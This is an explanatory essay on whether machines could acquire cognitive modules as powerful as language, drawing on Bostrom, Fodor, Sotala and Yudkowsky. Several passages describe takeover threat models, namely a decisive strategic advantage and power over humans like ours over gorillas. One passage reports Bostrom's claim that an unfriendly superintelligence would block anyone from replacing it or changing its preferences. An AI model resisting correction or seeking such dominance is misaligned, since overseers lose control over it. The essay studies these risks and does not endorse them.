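# Could a machine acquire new cognitive modules that give it an advantage comparable to human language?

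## Background on superintelligence, cognitive modules and language

Humans are closely related to chimpanzees and gorillas, yet the survival of those apes now depends on what humans do. Language is part of the usual explanation. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that if the cognitive modules for language made so large a difference, other modules that no human has might make another difference just as large. The question is whether such modules are possible, and whether a machine could acquire them.

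The vocabulary for discussing this comes from several fields, and some of the words mean different things to different writers.

### Superintelligence and its three forms

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators are better at arithmetic and chess programs are better at chess, but none of them is superintelligent, because none can do much else. Bostrom admits that the definition is vague, and he makes it more precise by distinguishing three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, compares them roughly to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

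A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. The simplest example is a whole brain emulation (a detailed computer simulation of a particular human brain) running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of the original brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects which together vastly outperform any existing thinker or organisation across many very general domains. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Firms and universities are familiar but weaker collective intelligences. They do best on problems that people can split into parts, work on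 in parallel and check separately.

The third form is the one that matters most here. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Nobody has ever met one, which makes an example hard to give, and Bostrom calls the concept "somewhat murky" for that reason. He explains it by proportion: a quality superintelligence is at least as far above us as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Suppose someone ran a chimpanzee's mind ten thousand times faster. It would get through a great many more chimpanzee thoughts, and a million chimpanzees would get through more still, but it is hard to believe that either arrangement would ever prove that there is no largest prime number. Something other than speed or numbers seems to be missing. (The intuition comes more easily about chimpanzees than about ourselves, and whether it carries over to us is a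 large part of the dispute.)

A collective whose members communicate well enough might become a single mind, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence of any of the three forms could in time build the other two. The forms differ in what each can do directly, before it has built anything. A new cognitive module would be a route to the quality form.

### What a cognitive module is

How hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much work the brain is doing. Looking round a room feels easy, while solving a textbook geometry problem feels hard. Yet Bostrom points out that it takes a massive amount of computation to turn the flat pattern of light reaching each eye into a room full of solid, recognisable objects. Any such pattern fits any number of possible scenes. A small ball close by, for example, can cast the same image as a large ball far away. Seeing feels effortless because the brain has dedicated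 machinery for it, which runs without our attention and mostly without our knowledge.

People have little or no specialized mental machinery for geometry problems, as they do for vision. A student has to work through a problem step by step, using general-purpose reasoning and a working memory that holds about four or five items. So the effort we feel reflects the machinery we have more than the difficulty of the task itself. A mind with the right machinery might see that a theorem was true, much as we see that a chair is in front of a table. Bostrom thinks that music perception, language use and social understanding come naturally to people because we have specialized machinery for them too.

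A cognitive module is a part of a mind specialised for processing one kind of information. Writers differ on what else the term implies.

The strict sense of "module" comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Fodor listed nine features, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes in detail. A system counts as a module if it has most of these features to an appreciable degree, though some matter more than others.

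Modules are fast, which in Fodor's sense means that they take half a second or less. Vision meets this standard. In one experiment, people matched pictures to descriptions with 96% accuracy when each picture was shown for only 167 milliseconds. Modules are also automatic. For example, an English speaker who hears English cannot choose to hear it as mere noise.

Fodor cared most about the feature he called informational encapsulation. An encapsulated system can use only its current input and the information it stores itself, not anything else the person knows. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, a drawing of two equal lines with arrowheads at their ends, pointing inwards on one line and outwards on the other. The lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length, because the visual system cannot use that knowledge. People also have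 little or no access to the steps a module goes through. A listener gets the meaning of a sentence without noticing the analysis of sounds and grammar that produced it.

A Fodorian module also has a narrow subject matter and fairly simple outputs (its output might be "dog", but hardly "proton"). It occupies particular neural circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a regular schedule. Children learning language, for example, typically produce single words at about twelve months and complex grammar at about twenty-four.

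Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that general reasoning was not. When people decide what to believe, anything they know might turn out to be relevant. Evidence from botany could in principle bear on a question in astronomy, and a system without access to most of what a person knows could not make the connection. A machine's new module, in this strict sense, would therefore supply information to general reasoning, as vision supplies a view of the room, but would not do that reasoning itself. Such a module might still be very valuable, since Fodor counted language among the modular systems.

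Other researchers use the word "module" much more freely. In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban proposed that a module is defined by functional specialisation, meaning that it has a particular job and a structure suited to that job. They compare modules to parts of the body such as skin, the liver and the eye, which are all specialised, though nobody expects one checklist of features to fit them all. On this view, whether a module is automatic or encapsulated depends on what it is for.

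A specialised module can only work on certain kinds of input. A system for judging how many things are present needs a scene that some earlier process has already divided into distinct objects, and a system for perceiving speech needs a signal derived from sound. Modules in this sense could exist for kinds of reasoning as well as for perception and language. Psychologists have proposed several reasoning modules, including one for detecting people who cheat in social exchanges.

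This looser definition fits machines awkwardly in one respect, because Barrett and Kurzban mean "function" in an evolutionary sense. A module's function is whatever led natural selection to favour it, and computer programs don't evolve by natural selection. The nearest equivalents are the purpose an engineer had in mind and the pressure that training puts on a system to perform well. Talking about a machine's modules therefore stretches the definition a little, though this seems harmless. Bostrom's own usage is closer to the looser sense than to Fodor's, since he writes of specialised circuitry and dedicated support for a kind of task and does not require that the circuitry be sealed off. Some researchers doubt that minds divide into modules of either kind.

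### What makes language a powerful representation

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear a call respond appropriately, for instance by running up a tree or looking at the sky. The system is useful but closed, because each call carries only one message. A monkey with fifteen calls would have fifteen messages, and a sixteenth call would add only one more.

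With ten nouns, five verbs and the rule that a sentence is a noun, then a verb, then a noun, a speaker can form 500 sentences (10 × 5 × 10). Adding one noun raises the total to 605 (11 × 5 × 11), so a single new word adds 105 sentences. Word order also carries meaning. "Leopards chase monkeys" and "monkeys chase leopards" use the same three words to describe different events.

The larger gain comes from a rule that can be applied to its own results. Suppose that putting a noun and "believe that" in front of any sentence makes another sentence. The original ten nouns and 500 sentences then give 5,000 sentences of the form "monkeys believe that leopards chase monkeys". Applying the rule again gives another 50,000, and this can be repeated without limit. A finite set of words and rules can therefore produce an unlimited number of expressions, much as ten digits are enough to write any whole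 number.

Linguists and philosophers care about how language combines words because this allows a huge number of sentences, and also because it lets people understand new ones. Someone who knows the words and the rules can understand a sentence that nobody has spoken before, since its meaning follows from its parts and how they fit together. Words like "not", "if" and "yesterday" let speakers talk about things that are absent, past, merely possible or false. No vervet monkey call means "there was no leopard here yesterday, but if the river drops one may cross tonight".

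A complex linguistic representation is a mental structure built by combining symbols according to rules, so that a finite number of symbols can express an unlimited number of thoughts. Because the structure is mental, a person can use it to plan without speaking, so it could be valuable to a solitary thinker as well as to a group. Although the rules set no limit, people can't understand every sentence the rules allow. For example, a sentence with forty "believe that"s in it is grammatical but impossible to follow.

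The vervet example slightly exaggerates the contrast between humans and other animals. Some primates join calls into short sequences, and researchers disagree about how much these resemble grammar. But nobody has found an animal that can combine its calls to express an unlimited range of new meanings, and Bostrom treats complex structured language as something other animals lack.

### Decisive strategic advantage and catastrophic risk

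Bostrom calls the most extreme kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Superintelligence is an ability and doesn't guarantee this advantage, which depends on the holder's position relative to everyone else. Two evenly matched rival superintelligences might each be far beyond any human being, yet neither would have a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom treats whether the leader would use the advantage to suppress its competitors as a separate question.

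People who study catastrophic risks, meaning risks to civilisation or the whole species, are interested in new cognitive modules because of what happened to the other apes. Gorillas are stronger than we are, but their future depends more on human decisions than on what gorillas do. People took land, timber and minerals without needing to hate gorillas, which could neither stop them nor, presumably, understand what was happening. A machine with a module as valuable as language might have the kind of advantage over humans that humans have over other apes. Our future would then depend on the machine's goals, and our good intentions would matter little unless they had somehow shaped those goals beforehand.

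Bostrom notes that our position is better than the gorillas' was in one respect, because we get to build the machine. Its makers could in principle give it values that protect human beings. He expects this to be difficult and thinks we would probably get only one attempt, because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences.

### Large language models and ablation

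Most of the present evidence comes from large language models, which are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and often train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. A neural network consists of many artificial neurons, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. Training adjusts the weights. Training, rather than an engineer, produces any parts a model has for grammar or arithmetic, so researchers have to search for them. One method is ablation, which means disabling or replacing part of a system to see which abilities suffer. Brain injuries are a rough natural counterpart. Damage to a small area sometimes destroys a person's ability to recognise faces, or to handle complex syntax, and leaves the rest of the mind working normally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this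 as a sign that a separable system was responsible for the lost ability. With ablation, unlike injury, a researcher can choose exactly which part to disable and can restore it afterwards.

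## Bostrom's argument from language to superintelligence

Bostrom makes the argument on pages 56 to 58 of *Superintelligence* to explain what a quality superintelligence would be. He starts with minds we know something about, namely animals that reason less well than we do and people who lack one particular talent. He then suggests that all humans may lack talents that some other mind could have.

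### Animals and people with narrow deficits

Animals do poorly at many of the things humans do well. They lack complex structured language, use tools only in rudimentary ways or not at all, can hardly plan for the distant future, and have little capacity for abstract reasoning. Bostrom thinks that elephants and whales probably have brains with more computing power than ours, so a lack of computing power can't be the whole explanation. The human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's but only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's (page 59).

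Bostrom argues that working together in large numbers is not enough to explain what sets humans apart. He says that people in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers still have many distinctively human abilities in a highly developed form, while ants lack them despite living in large, well-ordered societies. Chimpanzees and dolphins don't develop these abilities nearly as far as we do, even when human instructors train them intensively. He concludes that human achievements depend "to a significant extent", though not necessarily entirely, on particular features of our brains that depend on genes other animals lack.

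Bostrom admits in an endnote on page 271 that the hunter-gatherers are weaker evidence than they first seem. A small band may speak a language that developed in a much larger community, and use tools that a larger population invented before the band became isolated. Even a band that had always been alone would have inherited what its ancestors worked out. He suggests counting all those generations as one collective intelligence, each passing its results to the next. A few dozen hunter-gatherers therefore don't show what a few dozen human brains can do unaided. People who think culture made humans dominant rely heavily on this point.

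His other evidence comes from people with specific cognitive deficits. Those with congenital amusia can't hum or recognise simple tunes but perform normally in most other respects. Some autistic people have great difficulty with social understanding but function well in other areas. Bostrom sets aside dementia and other conditions that cause widespread loss of brain tissue, because he needs cases in which general ability is intact. If recognising a tune took only general ability, people with amusia could do it. They can't, so it must need something more, which Bostrom takes to be specialised circuitry.

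This leads Bostrom to the idea of an unrealised talent, a cognitive ability that no human has but that a mind with no more computing power than a human brain could have and benefit greatly from. Because of the limit on computing power, such a talent would come from organising the same resources differently rather than from greater speed.

Bostrom concludes that without the modules for complex linguistic representations, *Homo sapiens* "might have been" one more species of ape. He also concludes that if we gained a new set of modules that gave a comparable advantage, we "would become superintelligent".

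### What more minds could not do

It is natural to wonder whether a large enough number of ordinary minds could do the same work. Bostrom doubts it, partly because of differences among human beings. One man in a cork-lined bedroom wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and an office building full of hack writers would probably not have produced its equal. (Bostrom allows in a note that oral traditions gave us the Homeric epics, though some of the storytellers may have had uncommon gifts of their own.)

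Bostrom expects the problems that only a quality superintelligence could solve to have many interdependent parts, so nobody could divide them into pieces and check each piece separately, as engineers do with a spacecraft. Solving them might also require a representation too deep or complicated for us to discover or use. A group of ordinary people would fail unless they first made themselves more intelligent or already had a far better mind among them. Philosophy may contain such problems, and Bostrom speculates that our best philosophers, like dogs walking on their hind legs, are only just able to do it at all.

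"Unable" here means unable in practice. A Turing machine is a very simple imaginary computer that can carry out any computation that any computer can, given unlimited time and memory. Bostrom points out that a person with an IQ of 85 could learn to follow a Turing machine's steps using pencil and paper. That person could in principle compute anything a superintelligence could, but would presumably never come up with general relativity in practice. Bostrom thinks the practical limit is the one that matters, since every real mind has limited memory and time. Much of the dispute about whether human thought is already universal is over whether this answer is good enough.

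### Four claims in one passage

The passage about language runs together four claims that need different kinds of support:

- A gain comparable to language would make its owner superintelligent.
- There are possible talents, which no human has, that would be worth that much.
- A machine could acquire them.
- They would give the machine decisive power.

The claim that a comparable gain would amount to superintelligence is nearly true by definition, because Bostrom defines quality superintelligence by the distance between humans and other animals. If language accounts for our lead over chimpanzees, another gain of the same size would put its owner equally far above us.

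The "if" makes the claim close to true by definition, but not entirely. Language may account for only part of the distance between us and chimpanzees, in which case an equally large gain would cover only part of the distance to superintelligence. Losing an ability can also make more difference than gaining it, because the ability may depend on others to be useful, as a battery depends on the rest of the car. Humans without language might have been just another ape, but a chimpanzee that acquired only the language modules might still fall well short of a human. Bostrom's "might have been" allows for some doubt about how much language contributed, but his "would become" does not.

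The gain would also have to be broad. Bostrom wrote in a 2009 essay that a superintelligence would vastly outperform the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain", and his 2014 definition is nearly as demanding. A module that let people perceive a new kind of music would fall far short of this. Language helps with hunting, cooking, law and mathematics, so a comparable module would presumably have to help with a similar range of activities, though measuring that range would be a further problem. If "comparable" requires this breadth, it is safer to say that the gain would be superintelligence, but harder to show that such a gain is possible.

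Most of the disagreement is about whether talents of this kind are possible and whether a machine could acquire them. Bostrom partly builds decisive power into his description of unrealised talents by saying that their owners would do far better at a wide range of "strategically relevant tasks", though doing far better than before does not by itself amount to a decisive strategic advantage.

### From talents people lose to talents nobody has had

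The fact that people with amusia lack a talent most other people have doesn't show that there is some further talent everybody lacks. English would be much harder to write without the letter *e*, but a twenty-seventh letter would hardly improve it, because the existing letters are enough. The same might be true of the human set of talents, and evidence from deficits can't rule that out.

Bostrom writes only that deficits such as amusia suggest the idea of unrealised talents, and they do make the idea easier to take seriously. If everyone had amusia, nobody would consider it a disorder or have a word for it, because there would be no music to reveal what people were missing. We might be in the same position with some other talent, so the fact that we don't notice anything missing is poor evidence that nothing is.

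Bostrom's claim is difficult to check because we can't say exactly which problems are beyond us. He offers two possible reasons for this. People may not have tried very hard to identify these problems, since there is little point in describing work that no one can do. Some of the problems may also require abilities we lack even to think of them. More effort should produce some examples if the first reason is right, and *Superintelligence 5* lists finding feasible but unrealised talents as an open research project. But if we lack the necessary abilities, a failure to find examples would tell us very little.

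The deficits also do not show how valuable an unrealised talent would be. Amusia, which mostly affects music, shows that one talent can be missing while the rest of the mind works normally, but not that a single talent could transform everything else a mind does. Language is the passage's only example of a talent that valuable.

But language itself may be better evidence than the deficits. For nearly all of the history of animal life, complex language was an unrealised talent, meaning that it was possible but no animal had it. Someone who surveyed every species then and concluded that it was impossible would have been wrong. Bostrom describes the changes that set our ancestors apart as "relatively minor" changes in brain size and organisation (page 1). He argues on page 59 that if such small changes had such large consequences, the much greater changes possible in machines will probably have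 even larger ones.

Bostrom's argument generalizes from a single case, and the pattern might have ended with humans. Someone who thinks that a mind with language can in principle think anything will not expect another advance of the same kind. Still, the history of language is at least relevant to talents that no creature has yet had.

### Why evolution has not already produced such talents

If a new talent would be as useful as language, we would expect natural selection to have given it to us already. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) base a test on this idea, the evolutionary optimality challenge, for proposals to enhance humans through means such as drugs and genetic changes. Anyone who proposes an improvement to the human body or mind should be able to explain why we haven't already evolved to be that way.

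The challenge is strong here because very useful traits spread quickly. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 10% takes 92 generations, or about 2,300 years, to go from one in ten thousand people to half the population. With an advantage of 0.1%, it takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years. A talent as useful as language would presumably have given an advantage closer to 10% than to 0.1%, so it is hard to argue that the talent appeared long ago and hasn't had time to spread. Either the necessary mutations never came together, or the talent would not have been worth having at the time.

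Bostrom and Sandberg give three kinds of answer to the challenge. One is that the trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, the energy needed for extra mental machinery might have outweighed its benefits. The width of the birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head. Today many people have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections.

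The demands on us have changed too. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, and nobody needed to read before writing existed. In an updated version of the argument, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, say it would not be surprising if fairly minor changes to the brain greatly improved our formal mathematics and reading, since there has been little selection for those skills. The improvement might leave less of the brain for smell or for finding one's way by landmarks. The language argument probably needs this kind of answer most, because a talent could have been nearly useless to hunter-gatherers and enormously valuable in a world with science and engineering.

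Another answer is that natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, while people care about many other things. Greater mathematical ability, for example, might be good for us even if it left us with fewer children. But Bostrom and Sandberg warn that anyone who gives this answer needs a plausible account of how the trait would reduce fitness. If there isn't one, the trait may well have a serious side effect that nobody has understood. The answer is less useful for superintelligence than for human enhancement, because unrealised talents are supposed to help with strategically important tasks, and an ability to outwit rivals or secure resources would usually have helped our ancestors to have descendants as well.

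The remaining answer is that evolution can't build some things and can't easily reach others. No animal could grow a titanium skeleton, and brains could probably never have evolved silicon chips. Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though some large change would make them better. The appendix may be an example. Our ancestors might have been better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection can't shrink it away gradually.

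Evolution could not produce a cognitive talent that required many genetic changes and was a burden until all of them were in place. But an engineer can work backwards from the goal and, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, make all the changes at once.

Bostrom and Sandberg say that the argument about materials must show more than that evolution couldn't have used a particular *means*. If neurons could have provided the same talent as a silicon chip, we still need to know why they didn't. An unrealised talent, by definition, needs no more computing power than a brain already has, so the greater speed of chips doesn't explain why brains lack it, though evolution getting stuck at a local optimum might.

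These answers show that a useful talent could be possible even if we didn't evolve it. They don't identify such a talent, and shouldn't be expected to, because the challenge has to be answered separately for each proposed one. The history of language gives some independent reason to think that a talent's usefulness doesn't guarantee that it will evolve. Many social animals could presumably have made good use of a full language, but only our lineage acquired one.

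### What changes when the mind is a machine

In Bostrom's sentence about gaining new modules, "we" means human beings. He turns to machines on the next two pages, but he had already raised the idea in his 2009 essay, where he wrote that machines might have better architectures and learning algorithms than brains do. He added that these "qualitative" advantages might matter more than speed and memory, although they are harder to predict.

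The evolutionary objection is weaker for machines than for people. An endnote on page 273 of *Superintelligence* lists the limits on biological brains. A head has to fit through the birth canal. A large brain uses a lot of energy and is heavy to carry. The fibres that connect its regions take up more room than the regions themselves, so some useful connections may not fit. Blood can carry away only so much heat. Neurons are slow and noisy, and need constant maintenance. Bostrom says that a digital medium drastically relaxes these constraints, so a design that they ruled out in biological brains might be quite practical for an engineer to build.

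But even without the limit on head size, someone, or some training process, would still have to find a design for the extra space. Bostrom and colleagues assume that present-day engineers are much less capable than evolution, and look for special cases in which we can do better anyway. They add in a footnote that expecting to beat evolution will be more reasonable when technology is more advanced. This makes it plausible that machines could eventually acquire talents we lack, but gives little idea of when or how.

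A machine might also get the same results by other means. Bostrom notes on page 274 that the distinction between speed and quality is blurred for AI systems that aren't modelled on the brain. If such a system solved problems no human could solve, we might not be able to tell from its answers alone whether it had a new kind of module or was using an enormous amount of computing power on methods we would recognise.

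### Language as a module and as a technology

Bostrom uses language as an example in two ways. On page 55, while discussing collective superintelligence, he treats spoken language as a communications technology and lists it with cities, writing and printing. He says such improvements could be seen as having raised our collective ability to solve problems so much that another innovation of comparable impact would result in a collective superintelligence. On page 57, he treats language as an ability that depends on modules in the brain, and uses it to illustrate how much the quality of a mind can matter. His conclusion about modules has almost the same form as the one on page 55, but it leads to a different kind of superintelligence.

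Both could be true, since the modules let a person form and understand sentences, and the sentences let a group share what its members know. But the same benefit can't count in full as evidence for both conclusions. If most of the value of language lies in the thoughts it lets one person have, then a machine that acquired a comparable module could benefit from it alone. If most of the value lies in sharing, a human with the language modules and nobody to talk to might not be much better off than an ape. A machine with a comparable module might gain little until it had others like it to communicate with.

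Bostrom emphasizes what happens inside one mind when he writes of "complex linguistic representations". He offers hunter-gatherer bands as evidence that human abilities don't all depend on large groups. But he acknowledges in an endnote that even the smallest band benefits from the work of all its ancestors, so we can't use the bands to determine how much of human ability comes from individual minds and how much from other people's work.

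Bostrom gives another account in the preface, where he says that a "modest advantage in general intelligence" led humans to develop language, technology and complex social organisation, and that this advantage compounded as each generation built on the last (page vii). Here language is a result of our intelligence, whereas on page 57 it looks more like a cause. The accounts would be consistent if the language modules were part of what made us generally intelligent. If they weren't, the closest parallel to the human story would be a machine that needed no special module, only slightly better general intelligence and enough time to build on it.

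In a note to page 55, Bostrom says that the internet doesn't yet seem to have given us a boost on the scale of language or writing, but that it may eventually, since those earlier innovations took centuries or millennia to show their full potential. On this account, a gain comparable to language could arrive long before anyone became superintelligent. It could also come from a better way for existing minds to work together, without changing the minds themselves.

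## What the new modules might be

On page 61 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a machine might have new modules dedicated to work such as engineering, computer programming and business strategy, much as people have for vision.

People already do all of these things, so it isn't obvious why dedicated support for them would be more like acquiring language than acquiring a very good calculator. A module that went through the same steps as a human engineer would only be faster, but one that represented the problem in a new way might make most of the steps unnecessary. A well-known puzzle shows how large that effect can be.

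### What a new representation can do

A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off has 62 squares. A domino covers two neighbouring squares, so 31 dominoes have the same area as the board. Can they cover it?

The obvious approach is to lay down dominoes until some square can't be covered, then pick a few up and try another arrangement. An undamaged board has 12,988,816 coverings, which gives some idea of how many arrangements there are to explore. Even a thousand failures don't prove that the next attempt will fail.

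Every domino covers one black square and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But opposite corners are the same colour, so cutting them off leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover the board. The same argument works on a board with a million squares, where trial and error would be hopeless.

In *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1964) proposed the puzzle as a challenge for theorem-proving programs. The puzzle is easy to state in first-order logic, a formal language for describing objects and their properties, but McCarthy noted that the usual counting proof doesn't translate readily into that language. He conjectured that the problem would be very difficult for programs.

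McCarthy (1999), in *Creative Solutions to Problems*, explained that his logical version of the problem had symbols for the positions of squares and the direction in which a domino lay, but no way to express the colour of a square or even how many squares had a given property. He calls a solution creative if it uses concepts found neither in the statement of the problem nor in the general knowledge surrounding it. He counts the colours as such a concept because most people at first see them as irrelevant decoration.

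How much work the colours save depends on whether a person or a machine would otherwise do the search. McCarthy reports that a program by Mark Stickel settled the ordinary board without any creative idea in 5.3 seconds on a 1990s personal computer, using 256 true-or-false variables (one for each square and direction). So a search enormous for a person may be easy for a machine. The colours matter more on larger boards. Researchers later proved that the number of steps needed by resolution, a standard method of automatic proof, grows exponentially with the size of the board in McCarthy's version, but that short proofs exist if the program may introduce its own extra symbols.

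The mathematician Shmuel Winograd proved the same result without colour, by counting the dominoes that stick out from each row into the one below. The top row has seven squares, and dominoes lying along the row use them up in pairs, so an odd number must stick out downwards. These cover an odd number of the eight squares in the second row, which leaves an odd number of squares, so again an odd number of dominoes must stick out. There are seven boundaries between rows, and seven odd numbers add up to an odd number of vertical dominoes. By the same reasoning, the number of horizontal dominoes is odd. The total must therefore be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes. Both proofs rely on a property that stays the same however you arrange the dominoes.

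People found these proofs with the minds they already had, so the puzzle is an example of what a new representation can do, not of a new module. The colouring idea is also quite narrow. Suppose you remove the two squares next to a corner and two squares of the corner's colour elsewhere. That leaves 30 squares of each colour, so counting colours doesn't reveal a problem, but no domino can cover the corner. A representation as valuable as language would have to save as much work on a huge variety of problems as colouring saves on the original puzzle.

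### A sense for code

The best-known proposal for a new module is the "codic cortex", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested giving a machine in *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (2007). It would be specialised for perceiving computer code, as the visual cortex is for perceiving scenes. Human programmers have no such module. Yudkowsky compares a programmer to a blind painter who has to place one pixel at a time, and he thinks this is why our programs break so easily.

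According to Yudkowsky, the main job of a sense is to detect what stays the same when its signals change. A blue cup reflects different light at noon and at sunset but still looks blue. Natural light varies in roughly three independent ways, and the human eye has three kinds of colour receptor, which are just enough to correct for the lighting. Natural surfaces vary in five to seven ways, so three kinds of receptor can't distinguish all surfaces. Yudkowsky concludes that human colour vision is better suited to recognising the same object again than to telling every surface apart.

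Yudkowsky's example for code uses the Fibonacci numbers, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program finds a number in the sequence by calling itself to find the previous two, and those calls make further calls until they reach the two ones at the start. An iterative program starts from the two ones and works forwards, remembering only the latest two numbers. The two programs look quite different as text, and he asks what features a mind would need to extract to perceive them as "the same piece of code".

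Both programs give the same thirtieth Fibonacci number, 832,040, but a simple recursive program performs 832,039 additions to get there and the iterative one performs 28, a difference a programmer would want to know about. A machine with a good sense for code would presumably perceive the likeness and the difference together, as we can see both that a cup is blue and that it is in shadow.

No such sense could be perfect, because mathematicians have proved that no procedure can tell, for every possible pair of programs, whether the two always give the same results. Yudkowsky doesn't ask for perfection. Human vision is good at the kinds of scene we meet and almost useless on random dots, and he thinks a sense that worked equally well on all possible programs would probably be extracting the wrong kind of information.

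He also wants the senses to work in reverse, so that the machinery that recognises things can imagine them too. When you picture a red lemon, the colour changes but the texture and the curve of the surface stay as they were. A machine with a codic cortex might be able to imagine a program with one property changed and perceive at once what else would have to change.

Yudkowsky thinks a machine with this sense might beat people at programming before it matched their general intelligence. *Singularity and the codic cortex*, an unsigned post from the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes emerging technologies, argues that this is improbable. According to the post, simple programs can do the bookkeeping side of programming far faster than people can, but the hard part is inventing new concepts and understanding the program's subject matter, which takes the whole mind. Writing a program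 to schedule hospital staff, for example, requires some knowledge of hospitals. The post also points out that people have improved enormously at programming without any new organ, by inventing better languages and ideas. A few lines of code now do what took a box of punched cards in the 1970s.

This is a good objection to the idea that a codic cortex would be enough to make a machine a great programmer. But the module could still be useful, just as sight helps painters a great deal without telling them what to paint. The post predates AI systems that can program well, and whether current systems contain anything like a codic cortex is a separate, empirical question.

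### Modules for single tasks and a module for making modules

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, the researcher Kaj Sotala (2012) treats the codic cortex as one example of the modules that a self-modifying machine might design for whatever task it faced. Sotala argues that specialised modules are more effective than general ones because they can exploit the regularities of a particular problem. For example, the known methods for finding the longest route through a network without visiting any place twice are very slow in general. But if all the links are one-way and no route leads back to its starting point, a simple method finds the answer quickly. Project managers use this method to work out which chain of tasks determines how long a building will take to finish.

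Better algorithms can improve performance more than better hardware. Sotala cites a report to the US president which found that performance on one production-planning problem improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. This result makes it more plausible that a mind could gain a great deal without more computing power, as Bostrom's definition of an unrealised talent requires. However, it comes from a single benchmark, and faster production planning is hardly a new kind of thought.

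Sotala suggests that a mind able to design its own modules might eventually outperform biological minds in any domain, even without better hardware. He adds that improving a module that makes other modules would have a disproportionate effect. A better chemistry module makes a machine better at chemistry, while a better module-designing module may improve everything the machine designs afterwards, possibly including the next version of the designer.

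An earlier draft of Sotala's paper also considered connecting large models, such as weather simulations, directly to a mind. People can study only a small part of such a simulation at a time, so they can easily miss subtle errors. A mind with the simulation built in might notice the relevant details as quickly as we take in a picture.

Sotala acknowledges that all of this depends on whether minds are easy to understand and modify. Intelligence might have a compact theory, like relativity, or it might be a "swiss army knife" of separate tricks. If so, each new module might take about as much work as the last. It might also be impossible to work out how a whole mind will behave from how its parts behave. In that case a machine could still make many copies of itself, change each one slightly and keep the changes that helped. This would be slower, and harmful side effects might take a long time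 to appear. A module for making modules may therefore be possible only if the problem of designing minds has regularities to exploit.

### The example of number

The same earlier draft gave a human example of a gain in kind, from the psychologist Susan Carey's work on how children learn to count. Two-year-olds understand the word "one" but not the other number words. Six to nine months later they learn what "two" means, and some months after that they learn "three". Quite soon after that, they work out counting in general.

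The last step lets a child use any number word she can reach by counting, because she now understands that each word refers to one more than the word before it. Before that, she had learned the meanings of "one", "two" and "three" separately, and learning another word the same way would have added only a fourth. Sotala argued that a mind with general intelligence but no grasp of number couldn't think about mathematics, and so couldn't have many of the thoughts that science depends on.

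Number is a clearer example of a valuable new module than the chessboard, because it is useful almost everywhere. But children learn about number, usually from adults who already count, and they may not develop a new brain mechanism when they do. A machine might likewise gain a powerful new representation through learning, with no change to its basic design.

### Larger working memory and direct exchange of thoughts

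Some proposals would change how much a mind can hold or share without giving it a new kind of representation. Sotala thinks extra hardware might act like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought at once and consider more when making a decision.

He bases this expectation on Amdahl's law, which describes a limit on parallel computing. If a fraction *f* of a job can be split among *n* processors, the job runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast. With 90% of the job split among 1,000 processors, the speed-up is just under ten, because the remaining 10% still has to run in sequence. More processors may therefore add little speed, but they can still let a machine handle a larger version of the problem in about the same time. For a mind, this might mean considering more things together.

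People can keep about five items in mind, which form ten possible pairs. Fifty items would form 1,225, which is some reason to think that a mind with ten times the memory would also need much more processing to see how everything was related. A better-organised brain might hold more with the same resources, but Sotala's version of a larger memory relies on adding hardware, so it may not be an unrealised talent in Bostrom's sense.

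The other proposal in this group is for machines to exchange thoughts directly. When people talk, the listener has to turn words back into concepts, and misunderstandings arise because people attach slightly different concepts to the same word. Sotala points out that copies of one mind would have very similar concepts and so would misunderstand each other less. Minds that differed more could use special modules to predict how a listener might misread a message and add what was needed to prevent it. They might also send parts of their concepts without putting them into words.

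Machines could share skills in the same way. A person needs years to become a surgeon, however many surgeons there already are. If one machine mastered a skill and could store it as a self-contained module, any compatible machine could gain the skill as soon as it received a copy. But machines that started out as copies might become less alike as they learned different things, and a skill stored by one might then be unusable by another. Exchange also doesn't create thoughts, so identical machines with no concept of number could share their thoughts perfectly and still lack that concept.

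### Four tests of likeness to language

To compare these candidates with language, we need to say what makes language so useful. Four properties seem especially important:

- It combines parts without limit.
- It serves many domains.
- It lets one mind pass on what it has worked out to another.
- It lets knowledge accumulate, because people can correct and extend what they were told.

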